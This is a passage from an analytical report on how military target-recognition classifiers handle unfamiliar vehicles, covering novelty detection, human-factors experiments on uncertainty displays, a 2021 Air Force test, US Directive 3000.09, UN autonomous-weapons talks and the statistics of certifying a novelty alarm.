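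Sonar probably poses the same problem. A passive sonar classifier identifies a vessel by the sound of its engines and propellers. That sound changes with speed, and the temperature and depth of the water alter it on the way to the hydrophone. A known submarine at an unusual speed could therefore score like an unknown one. A navy can record its own ships at many speeds and in many waters, but it has far fewer chances to record foreign submarines. The severity of the conflict would depend on whether one vessel's sound varies more across conditions than it differs from a similar vessel's, which radar and radio experiments cannot show.

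### Deception as a source of novel inputs

None of the novel inputs in these experiments were designed to cause errors. An enemy can, however, alter a known vehicle until the classifier mislabels it. The vehicle still belongs to a trained class, but its image comes from conditions chosen because the classifier fails under them. Average results over ordinary changes of angle or background are a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform on such images.

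Ye and colleagues measured how well disagreement between runs of a Bayesian network reveals altered targets. They tested three networks on MSTAR vehicles with a few added radar reflectors. A threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered images caught between 66% and 86% of altered ones, depending on the network and the alteration. A threshold that flagged 20% of unaltered images caught between 81% and 92%.

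If 100 of 10,000 vehicles carry such an alteration, at most 8% of the alerts at the 10% setting are genuine. The unaltered images came from the standard MSTAR test, in which the viewing angle hardly changes. Known vehicles seen at a steeper angle would probably also raise the uncertainty, and the operator could not tell from the alarm whether an alteration or an unusual angle had caused it.

Ye and colleagues produce a second map for flagged images, which marks the points that contributed most to the network's output. It located 69% to 94% of the added reflectors. The marked points give a human reviewer something specific to check, unlike the whole-scene heat maps, which were brightest over the real targets.

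The alterations in the test were designed to change the classifier's answer but not to evade the uncertainty check. An opponent who knew about the check would have reason to look for alterations that also keep uncertainty low, so the detection rates are better read as results against an uninformed opponent.

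## Experiments with people who see the uncertainty signal

Even a perfect novelty detector would not help if the operator ignored or misread its alerts. Most of the relevant experiments come from combat identification, the task of telling friends, enemies and neutrals apart before firing. The identification aids usually gave a simple answer, such as "friend" or "unknown", and the researchers controlled how often it was wrong. None of the experiments below gave a weapon crew alerts from a neural network's novelty detector, so the evidence is indirect.

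### Following an imperfect aid

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) compared misuse, which is relying on an aid when one shouldn't, with disuse, which is ignoring an aid that would have helped. In the experiment, 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. They worked either without an aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, and about twice as common overall (27% against 13%).

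Some misuse is unavoidable, because it is reasonable to follow an aid that is right 90% of the time, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Following the aid is harder to justify at 60% accuracy, when it is wrong on four slides in ten. A target classifier's accuracy could fall in the same way when the viewing angle changes. If operators respond as the students did, many will keep following it.

One remedy is to tell people how reliable the aid is. Researchers at the University of Toronto tested this for Canada's defence research agency, and *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises their work. In an experiment that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published in 2009, participants had difficulty estimating an aid's reliability from experience. Their use of the aid depended on their trust in it, which depended on their often mistaken beliefs about its reliability. When the researchers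 told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance both became more appropriate.

To judge whether reliance is appropriate, the Toronto group compared each participant's decisions with the best possible ones. In signal detection theory, on which they based the method, a shooter should fire when the visible evidence favours "enemy" over "friend" by more than a factor of

(chance of friend / chance of enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of missing an enemy).

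Suppose 80% of the figures that an aid marks "unknown" are enemies, and both errors are equally bad. The factor is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the shooter should fire even when the visible evidence somewhat favours "friend". A person who would shoot 84% of enemies and 16% of friends without an aid, when the two are equally common, should shoot 95% of the enemies and 38% of the friends after an "unknown". If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as missing an enemy, the factor rises to 2.5, and the same person should shoot 71% of the enemies and 7% of the friends. Someone who fires more readily than the best policy allows is relying on the "unknown" too much.

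The calculation requires the aid's true reliability, which the researchers knew because they had set it. An army can disclose only the reliability it measured in testing. If a classifier was right on 95% of test images but is right on only 60% of images from a steeper angle, disclosing the 95% figure will encourage operators to rely on the classifier too much at that angle.

How reliability is displayed also matters. In an experiment published by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in 2011, the Toronto group compared showing reliability next to the identification with showing it within the identification. One graphic broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. According to Bryant, participants told friends from enemies better with this graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both identity and reliability. This suggests that a novelty warning should change the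 class label itself, for example by making "tank" fade, instead of appearing elsewhere on the screen.

### What soldiers make of "unknown"

Armies already have rifle-mounted devices that can show "unknown". A soldier points the device at a person and sends a coded signal. If a friend's transponder replies, the device shows "friend". If there is no reply, it shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing.

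*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech study, tested a simulated version of this device with live ammunition. Twelve American military police fired at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each target stayed up for three to four seconds or until hit. Targets in standard US camouflage represented friends, and targets in tiger stripes represented enemies. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. They fired without the device, with a version that recognised all friends, and with one that recognised only 60% of them. When a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle, a headset played "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown".

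The number of friendly targets the soldiers shot depended on how dark the goggles were, how reliable the device was and the combination of the two. The researchers had predicted that darker goggles would increase these shootings, that a reliable device would reduce them, and that soldiers who could see little would rely on the device more, even when it was unreliable. The device had no significant effect on how many enemies the soldiers missed, although twelve people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

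An "unknown" was stronger evidence of an enemy in this experiment than it would often be in war, because each condition had ten enemies and only five friends. The perfect device returned "unknown" for the ten enemies only. The 60% device also returned it for two friends, so ten of its twelve "unknowns" were enemies. With 50 friends and ten enemies, the same device would return "unknown" for 20 friends and all ten enemies, so two in three "unknowns" would be friends.

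A novelty alert is even weaker evidence of allegiance. It means that a vehicle differs from the training data, which may be true of an enemy launcher, a farm machine or an ally's new truck. Soldiers used to a device whose "unknown" usually means "enemy" could interpret the word the same way when a classifier uses it. None of these experiments tested whether they do, but a designer could avoid the risk by choosing a different word.

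Expectations can also make people more likely to judge a contact hostile. In an experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and each met 48 figures. Before some blocks of trials, they read a text that mentioned a general threat. They were then more likely to report hostile contacts and mistook friends or neutrals for enemies more often, though the increase in these errors was only marginal. Still, a novelty alert is most likely to arrive when a crew already expects an attack, and an ambiguous warning lets that expectation influence their judgment more.

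#### When the aid shows nothing

The absence of a signal can also mislead. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested two aids with 24 volunteers, including defence staff and students, who guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game and had to shoot only enemies. In one condition, the rifle carried a device that lit up blue when aimed at a friend. In another, the volunteers could call up a map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. Both aids raised the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot, and they worked about equally well.

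In a second experiment, also with 24 volunteers, the map sometimes lagged ten seconds behind events. The volunteers still shot more than 90% of enemies, but they shot friends much more often. One plausible reason is that they saw a figure where the map showed no blue dot and concluded that it was not a friend.

Telling the volunteers about the lag made no difference. They all completed the block without a warning first, so habits from it may have carried over. The warning also gave them little to act on. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, and volunteers who knew the map was old still couldn't tell which way the person had gone.

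An operator whose novelty detector does not flag a vehicle is in a similar position. The lack of a flag suggests that the vehicle is of a familiar type, but the detector may have missed an unfamiliar one. If the crew learned in training that the detector misses, say, half of all vehicles of unfamiliar types, they still wouldn't know which unflagged vehicles those were, and could only become more cautious about all of them.

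### Confidence that rises and falls

A single reliability figure describes an aid's average performance, but an operator has to decide about one vehicle. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether people do better when they see an aid's confidence change from moment to moment. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence. The pilots who saw the current confidence had fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work.

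This is the most encouraging result for displaying uncertainty, because the experiment involved experienced professionals and measured stalls in a simulator instead of answers to a questionnaire about trust. Not every experiment with this kind of information has found that it helps people rely on an aid more appropriately. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, stress that users must keep adjusting their trust as a system's performance fluctuates or as it conflicts with other information. A changing confidence display gives them a reason to do so.

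Displaying confidence helps only if it falls when accuracy does. If a steeper viewing angle cuts accuracy from 95% to 60% but the displayed confidence drops only to 90%, an operator who follows the display will lower their trust far too little. Without a number, the same operator might have noticed the odd angle and looked more carefully. If the display labels an unknown vehicle "tank, 98%", it gives the operator a reason to act on a wrong answer.

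A well-calibrated probability helps operators only if they notice it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* reports a small test of two ways to show uncertainty on a military map display. Users understood the situation best when labels on the map showed the probabilities, so they didn't have to hover over a symbol to see them. But the simulated scenario paused at each decision point, so the test doesn't show whether people would read the labels during a fast engagement.

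### Lists of candidate classes

Prediction sets express doubt as a list of possible classes instead of a percentage. Conformal methods build these lists to contain the true class at a chosen rate. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested prediction sets in the largest of these experiments, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to label 16 photographs with one of 1,000 classes. Four of the photographs were clean, and the other twelve had severe blur, snow or frost added by software.

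Each participant worked with one of four displays: no advice, the classifier's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set with a target coverage of 95%. They could also search the full list of classes and choose any of them. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct label. Those without advice labelled 41% of the photographs correctly, compared with 63% for those who saw the top answer, 64% for the top ten and 66% for the prediction set.

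People's accuracy differed little overall between the three kinds of advice, but it differed a lot on some images. On corrupted photographs that were easy for the classifier, people who saw its top answer were right 90% of the time, those who saw its top ten answers 86%, and those who saw the prediction set 80%. The classifier's top answer was correct for all of these photographs, so a longer list only added wrong answers.

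On corrupted photographs that the classifier found hard, the order changed. The table divides them by the length of the prediction set, which averaged 30 classes in one group and 91 in the other. For each group it gives the share of photographs for which the display contained the right class, and the share that people labelled correctly:

| Display | Sets of about 30: right class shown | People correct | Sets of about 91: right class shown | People correct |
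|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | 24% | none | 52% |
| Top answer | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

Prediction sets helped a lot in the first group, but in the second, people who saw them did only as well as people who had no advice. In both groups, people who saw just the top answer did worse than people who saw nothing. Some of them evidently accepted a wrong answer over their own better guess. People without advice did twice as well on the photographs with the longest sets, so the classifier's difficulty was also a poor guide to human difficulty.

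Set size mattered more on clean photographs that were hard for the classifier. People were right 74% of the time with sets of about eight classes, 65% with the top ten answers and 56% with the top answer alone, though the margins of error overlapped. Accuracy fell to 53% with sets of about 51 classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large sets take more effort to search. A classifier with ten vehicle classes cannot produce sets that large, so this effect would be smaller for a weapon operator.

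#### Why the experiment does not cover unknown objects

Blur and snow changed the conditions of the photographs, but every corrupted photograph still belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. The prediction sets for the hard ones still contained the right class 90% of the time because they became longer. Longer sets would not help with an object that belongs to none of the classes.

The closest result in the table is for the first group's top answer, which was wrong for every photograph. People who saw it were right 17% of the time, seven percentage points less than people who saw no answer. Wrong advice may have lowered their accuracy because the display gave no hint that the right answer was a different one. The researchers chose these photographs partly because the classifier did badly on them, so the result shows how people react to a wrong answer but not how often they would see one.

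On corrupted photographs, 48% of participants who saw prediction sets chose all their answers from the predictions they were shown, compared with 25% of those who saw the top ten predictions and about 3% of those who saw a single prediction. People apparently treated a list as the range of possible answers. An operator who does the same with a vehicle that belongs to none of the classifier's classes will always choose a wrong class.

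Some systems would force people to make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which one system let people choose only from the prediction set. The results suggest that decisions are more reliable under this restriction when the classifier is well calibrated, because the set usually contains the right class. But if an unknown vehicle appeared, the operator would have no way to say so. A target display that uses candidate lists would always need a "none of these" option.

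Participants also overestimated how much the displays helped them. At the end, they said they would pay an average of between $1.70 and $1.84 to use the same display again, but the displays had raised their earnings by only about 90 cents to a dollar. Prediction sets had helped most, yet people offered slightly less for them than for the top ten. An army that chose a display by asking crews which one they valued could therefore choose a less helpful one.

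### Percentage, label or list

The three forms of warning fail in different ways. Suppose a classifier trained on ten vehicle types meets an eleventh that resembles a tank. The table gives invented displays for a case in which the system misses the novelty and one in which it responds to it. The last column is a judgement based on the experiments above:

| Form | Novelty missed | Novelty noticed | Likely mistake when noticed |
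|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Tank, 98%" | "Tank, 30%" | Treating the vehicle as a doubtful tank |
| "Unknown" label | "Tank" | "Unknown" | Taking "unknown" to mean "enemy" |
| Candidate list | "Tank" | All ten types, or an empty list | Picking the likeliest type on the list |

The middle column, where the system misses the novelty, matters most for safety, and the three forms hardly differ there. No display can warn of novelty that the detector has not picked up, so all three identify the object as a tank, and only the percentage adds false assurance.

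When the detector does respond, a percentage doesn't show why confidence is low. A confidence of 30% could mean that a known tank is half hidden or that the vehicle is of no known type, and a second look with the same classifier helps only in the first case. A list of possible types has the same weakness. An "unknown" label distinguishes the two cases, provided that the crew learns what it means and the system doesn't also use it for low confidence.

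A possible design would combine the forms. For a known vehicle in poor view, the display could list two or three candidates. For a vehicle that the detector flags as novel, it could replace the class name with "unlike any trained type". Two of the findings support removing the name. People did better when one symbol showed both identity and reliability, and people who saw only a wrong answer did worse than those who saw no answer. But a false alarm would then hide a correct label, so the false alarm rate would matter even more.

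### Frequent false alerts

Novelty alerts will mostly be false wherever new vehicles are rare. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, measured how false marks affect a search for tanks. They asked 140 people (83 students and 57 online workers) to click on every tank in computer-generated grassland scenes with up to eight targets each. Small tank icons hovered over the scene to help, as they might in a soldier's head-mounted display.

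The aid's errors were misses for one group (some tanks had no icon) and false alarms for the other (some icons appeared over houses). Each participant used six versions of the aid, with reliability from 25% to 100%. At 85%, for instance, the aid marked 30 of 36 targets correctly and made six errors. Performance fell with reliability in both groups, but false alarms reduced it more than the same number of misses did. Errors also harmed performance more when the targets were far away, where an aid would be most useful.

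Participants' ratings of their trust and workload changed less than their performance did. Monfort and colleagues conclude that soldiers might not be aware of how the aid affects them. The earlier research they review is mixed. In some experiments, false alarms and misses did similar harm, and in a few, people trusted an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. In one experiment, an aid that missed 70% of targets still improved a visual search. Whether false alarms or misses do more harm probably depends on the task.

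Misses are more serious for a novelty detector than they were in this experiment. A tank without an icon looked exactly as it would have without the aid, so the participant lost only some help. When a novelty detector misses a new vehicle, the classifier gives the user a confident but wrong name for it. The finding that misses do less harm is therefore not a reason to make a novelty detector less sensitive.

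False alarms would also be more frequent than in the experiment, where one icon in four was correct even in the worst version of the false-alarm aid. In the earlier example of a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one alert in 14 was genuine. Participants used each version of the aid for nine scenes, whereas a crew would receive false novelty alerts for weeks. The experiment therefore probably understates how much such alerts would wear down an operator's attention.

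A good detector can be of little use if the crew ignores most of its alerts. Suppose a detector flags 80% of new vehicles, but the crew has learned to inspect only one alert in ten. The crew then inspects 8% of the new vehicles. If a worse detector flagged only half of the new vehicles but the crew inspected every alert, they would inspect 50%. Measures such as AUROC do not capture this difference because it depends on how the crew responds to alerts.

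PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports research on the "pull-down effect", in which a person's distrust of one drone lowers their trust in the whole swarm. Experienced fighter pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, which suggests that expertise limits the effect. Similarly, a crew that tires of a novelty detector's false alerts could start to doubt the classifier's correct answers, unless the crew has the experience to judge the two separately.

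### Seconds to decide

Participants in most of these experiments had ample time to read the displays. Those in the photograph experiment took about 20 minutes for 16 images, or 75 seconds per image, and those who saw longer lists took slightly longer. The search for tanks had no time limit, although the instructions asked for speed. At three labels a second, reading a list of 91 classes would take half a minute.

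The live-fire experiment came closest to the pace of combat, with targets that disappeared after three or four seconds. Interrogating a target before firing caused no practical increase in the soldiers' reaction time. This is good evidence that people can use a one-word spoken signal within a few seconds, but not that they can use a percentage or a list, which they would have to read and weigh.

People who get a fast signal must also decide what to do next. A soldier who hears "friend" doesn't fire, and in the experiment a soldier who heard "unknown" could check the camouflage pattern through the goggles. A drone operator who learns that a vehicle is unlike any type the classifier was trained on may have no similar cue to check in time. The alert can then only make the operator more or less likely to fire, and the rules of engagement will probably determine which.

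### Students, online workers and weapon crews

Few of the people in these experiments resembled a weapon crew:

| Experiment | Participants | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged soldiers on slides | 91 students | Not known |
| Live fire with an identification device | 12 military police | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Checkpoint game | 24 volunteers in each of two experiments | While the figure was in view |
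| Icing aid | 30 instructor pilots | Simulated flight |
| Labelling photographs | 600 online workers | None |
| Search for tanks | 140 students and online workers | None |

Students and online workers are suitable participants for studying perception and reading, because military training probably has little effect on whether people search a list of 50 classes less well than a list of eight, or whether a false icon attracts their attention. Monfort and colleagues defend their choice of participants this way, noting that the task was simple visual search and that the icon was a picture of a tank instead of a standard military symbol. Large samples are also easier to recruit online, and a study with twelve soldiers can detect only large effects.

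These experiments are much less suitable for predicting how often a crew would fire. That depends on training, orders, fear, fatigue and the consequences of a mistake, which the experiments either left out or invented. In earlier pilot studies, participants worried so much about shooting friends that they were overly cautious. Bryant and Smith therefore told later participants that enemy fighters were planning to attack an orphanage. The share of friends shot in the game depends on that story as well as the aids, so only the differences between conditions are very informative about the aids.

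In the photograph experiment, every wrong label cost the same 25 cents, whereas a weapon crew's mistakes differ greatly in their consequences. Crews with real responsibility might check the classifier's answers more carefully than online workers do. They might also follow those answers more closely, since blaming the system is easier than explaining why they overruled it. The experiments do not show which tendency would be stronger.

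Testing this on crews in realistic conditions has proved difficult. The Canadian project planned to study decisions in a field exercise, but Bryant reports that the team dropped the plan because no exercise it found allowed enough experimental control. Organisers were reluctant to change their training plans, and at one candidate exercise in Florida in 2008, the air controllers who made key identification decisions were helping to run the event instead of taking part. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that defence research has focused more on technical features meant to build trust into the system than on directly studying trust between people and machines.

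A more informative experiment would use trained crews and a classifier's real outputs. For days, the crews would see mostly familiar vehicles and mostly false alerts before a few vehicles of unknown types appeared, some flagged and some not. Researchers would record whether the crews fired, held fire or looked again rather than rely on trust ratings, which followed performance poorly in the search for tanks. A comparison group without novelty alerts would show whether the alerts changed any decisions.

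## Field tests and military testing requirements

The best-known evidence about a target classifier's confidence outside the laboratory is a few remarks by one US Air Force general. He described a serious failure but left out most of what an engineer would need to explain it. Military rules could fill that gap by requiring developers to measure how well a classifier recognises novel inputs, but neither the main US directive nor the latest full draft from the United Nations talks requires this.

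### The 2021 Air Force test

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate was 90%.

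If the 90% was the program's average confidence and the 25% was its accuracy on the same answers, its ECE was at least 65%, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. For comparison, the unadjusted CIFAR-10 network that Ovadia and colleagues tested had an ECE above 28.8% on only a quarter of the distorted test sets.

Simpson's words could have other meanings, however. The 90% may be the share of the program's answers that passed some confidence threshold, or the success rate that its developers expected after the earlier test. In the second case, the program might not have given a confidence for each image. The 25% is also ambiguous, because a program that searches for missiles can fail by overlooking them, which produces no confidence score, or by marking other objects as missiles. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong", which suggests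 that it marked other objects as missiles, but he did not give the two kinds of error separately.

He gave no sample size either. If the program was right on 5 of 20 images, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 49%. With 50 of 200, the range narrows to between 19% and 32%. Even four independent images could expose the overconfidence, though, because a program that is really right 90% of the time would get at most one of the four right less than 0.4% of the time. But if all the images came from one pass over one site, they would be closer to a single case, and the failure might be peculiar to that site.

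The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody outside the programme can tell which change caused the poor performance. The change in angle alone could explain it, since accuracy in Shaya's radar experiments averaged 26% when the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away. Simpson also did not identify the model or explain how it computed its confidence, so the test is not evidence against ensembles, temperature scaling or any other particular remedy.

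The test also provides little evidence about novelty detection. Simpson did not mention a novelty detector, and one might have raised an alarm, since the detector that Rainey and colleagues tested flagged most real images taken at an unfamiliar angle. The missiles were apparently of the kind the program was built to find, but seen under changed conditions, so the test does not show how the program would have treated a type of missile it had never seen.

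Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One cited, similarly explained that a classifier becomes brittle when too much of its training data comes from one vantage point. More overhead images would probably have raised the accuracy. But the shortage does not excuse the high confidence, because operators rely on the confidence score most when inputs fall outside the training data. Defense One also noted that pictures of pedestrians are easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificially generated images, which differ from real ones in ways that can also mislead a classifier.

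Simpson had good access to the programme and no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure, so his account is credible evidence that a military classifier can be badly overconfident on real sensor data. But it is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it cannot show how common the problem is. He did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing AI for finding targets.

In 2026, Military Times wrote that the program scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", which sounds like a field trial, but Defense One's earlier report described only an experimental program that received data from a second sensor.

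#### Drones in Ukraine

Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for the same article said that, with drones now in use, they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator. One company representative said this is meant to protect civilians.

That arrangement means an operator could act on a novelty alert, but it does not show that operators receive such alerts. It also protects civilians only to the extent that the operator can catch the classifier's mistakes. An operator with a clear camera image may recognise a farm machine that the software has labelled a tank. If the picture is poor or the drone is seconds from impact, the operator may rely on the label. The companies also have a commercial reason to stress human control, and a statement about who decides does not show how often the software is wrong or whether its confidence falls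 when it is.

### What the US directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human action, while semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive may soon change. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for annual reviews. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or sped up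 fielding. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

#### Stopping or asking the operator

One provision comes close to requiring abstention. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

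A weapon can check its time limit with a clock and its area with a satellite receiver, but it has no comparable instrument for checking whether the vehicle below belongs to a trained class. Suppose a commander intends to strike only T-72 tanks, and the classifier labels a civilian excavator "T-72, 98%". The strike would violate the commander's intentions, but the weapon would detect no error, so it would neither stop nor request operator input. The rule that it must stop or request input works for novel objects only if the weapon can already detect them reliably.

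Several other provisions bear on novelty. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the wording, not an official reading:

| Subject | Requirement | How a developer might comply without a novelty alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Operator display | Clear feedback on system status | Show the state of the sensor, radio link and weapon |
| Testing of AI | Confirm that the AI is robust according to its design requirements | Leave novel objects out of the design requirements |
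| Reprogramming | Confirm that engineers can quickly adapt the algorithms to new data | Add a new vehicle after analysts have identified it |
| Monitoring | Watch for changes in the environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures | Have analysts review recorded data weeks later |

The directive comes closest to addressing distribution shift in its monitoring provision. That provision concerns the system over its service life, so a programme could meet it without warning an operator about the vehicle on the screen. It is also part of a senior review that many weapons do not need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including those that identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, so the classifiers most likely to advise an operator are among the least likely to face the review. Such weapons still fall under a more general duty to monitor for changes that call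 for further testing. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its intended targets, intended environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. This requirement covers changes that planners foresee. If an enemy fields a new launcher without warning, the weapon's intended use has not changed, and the problem may first appear when the classifier mislabels the launcher.

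The directive sets no maximum miss rate and no minimum number of test cases. It leaves the standards to senior officials, one of whom oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An individual programme could also write a novelty test into its own design requirements. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and makes clear that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. An alarm that rejected most known tanks from a new angle would therefore be hard to justify, even if it flagged every unknown vehicle.

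### What the United Nations talks have produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements for a possible agreement. One full draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dates from 18 December 2025. (The initials stand for Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems.)

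The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit an attack's effects as the law of war requires. It also asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations, provide understandable displays, train operators in the weapons' limits, and reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Like the US directive, it does not require that a weapon detect novel inputs or that its confidence match its accuracy.

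Under several measures in the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, which would make novel objects less common. A weapon that operates for ten minutes over a stretch of sea without civilian traffic will encounter fewer unfamiliar objects than one that searches a province for a week. Commanders can enforce these limits without trusting the classifier. The limits help less on a crowded road, and an enemy can still bring a new vehicle into the permitted area.

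The prohibition on unforeseeable effects could support a stricter rule. A lawyer might argue that a commander may not use a classifier that labels unknown vehicles with high confidence where such vehicles are likely, because nobody can anticipate its effects. A commander could reply that the limits on area and target type already make the effects foreseeable. The draft does not specify how often a weapon may be wrong before its effects count as unforeseeable.

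A United Nations (2026) transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, credits the report with affirming the need for human control and judgment. It also criticises the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that participants at a January meeting had already noted that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft. A requirement for predictable or reliable behaviour would have given states a basis for demanding an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, although it would not have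 specified one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the text to go further. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a lorry may be military only because of what it carries. This would remove some of the hardest cases from the list of permitted targets, but a classifier could still label a lorry as a tank.

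Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including a majority of the convention's members, but the November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), governments have two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional. As of December 2026, the talks have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons, including on novelty detection.

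### Why a novelty alarm is hard to certify

Suppose a government did decide to require a novelty alarm, with a miss rate of no more than 1%. Testers would have to show the alarm a number of novel objects and count the ones it missed. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n cases is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

With m = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049. An alarm with a miss rate of 1% would therefore pass 300 cases without a miss slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse alarm would pass even less often. So if an alarm does pass, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. As a rough guide, zero misses in n cases puts the limit at 3/n. A single miss makes the test considerably longer:

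| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Showing that an alarm has a miss rate below 0.1% would take almost 3,000 cases without a miss, far more than the handful of images that could reveal a failure in the Air Force test.

The test also has to include known vehicles, because an alarm that flags every input would pass the first part. Known vehicles are much easier to test, since an army can collect images of them in large numbers. The overlapping scores in Inkawhich's radar experiment suggest that present detectors would struggle to pass both parts.

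#### Images are not cases

The calculation assumes that each case is drawn independently from the novel objects the alarm will encounter. Three hundred images of one new launcher do not meet this assumption, because the results are likely to be correlated. If the network computes the same features for the launcher as for a known truck, the alarm will probably miss the launcher in most of the images. If the alarm detects the launcher in one image, it will probably detect it in most of the others. The images show how well the alarm detects that launcher, but provide very little evidence about how well it will detect the next new vehicle.

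The table gives the extreme version, in which the alarm either catches every image of a vehicle type or misses every one. Each test has 300 images and no misses:

| Test set | Independent cases | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 types, one image each | 300 | 1% |
| 30 types, ten images each | 30 | 10% |
| 10 types, 30 images each | 10 | 26% |
| One type, 300 images | 1 | 95% |

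Real alarms fall somewhere in between, because viewing angle and background also affect the result. If images of the same type have a correlation of 0.5, 300 images of ten types are equivalent to about 19 independent cases under a standard approximation, and the limit becomes 14%.

Testers cannot easily find 300 types of novel vehicle. Even if an alarm detected all 40 types in ATRNet-STAR, its miss rate for new types could still be about 7%. An average across types also hides the worst case. An alarm that always detects nine types and never detects the tenth has an average miss rate of 10%, but a crew that meets the tenth type will get no warning, however many times it observes the vehicle.

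#### Novelty of the kind sampled

Adding easy cases to a test can make a weak alarm look strong. Suppose 250 of the 300 cases are clutter and damaged images, and 50 are unfamiliar vehicles. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1% for that mixture but about 6% for vehicles. The higher figure is the relevant one if the operator mainly needs warnings about vehicles, but someone reading a certificate that states only the overall rate would not see it.

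The deeper difficulty is that an enemy chooses which novel objects appear. The US directive calls for tests against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. A team of testers could build disguises and decoys for that purpose, but the results would apply only to the designs they thought of. An enemy with more time, or with a captured copy of the classifier, might find a disguise they missed. Adding more independent test cases would not correct for this if the cases all came from the testers.

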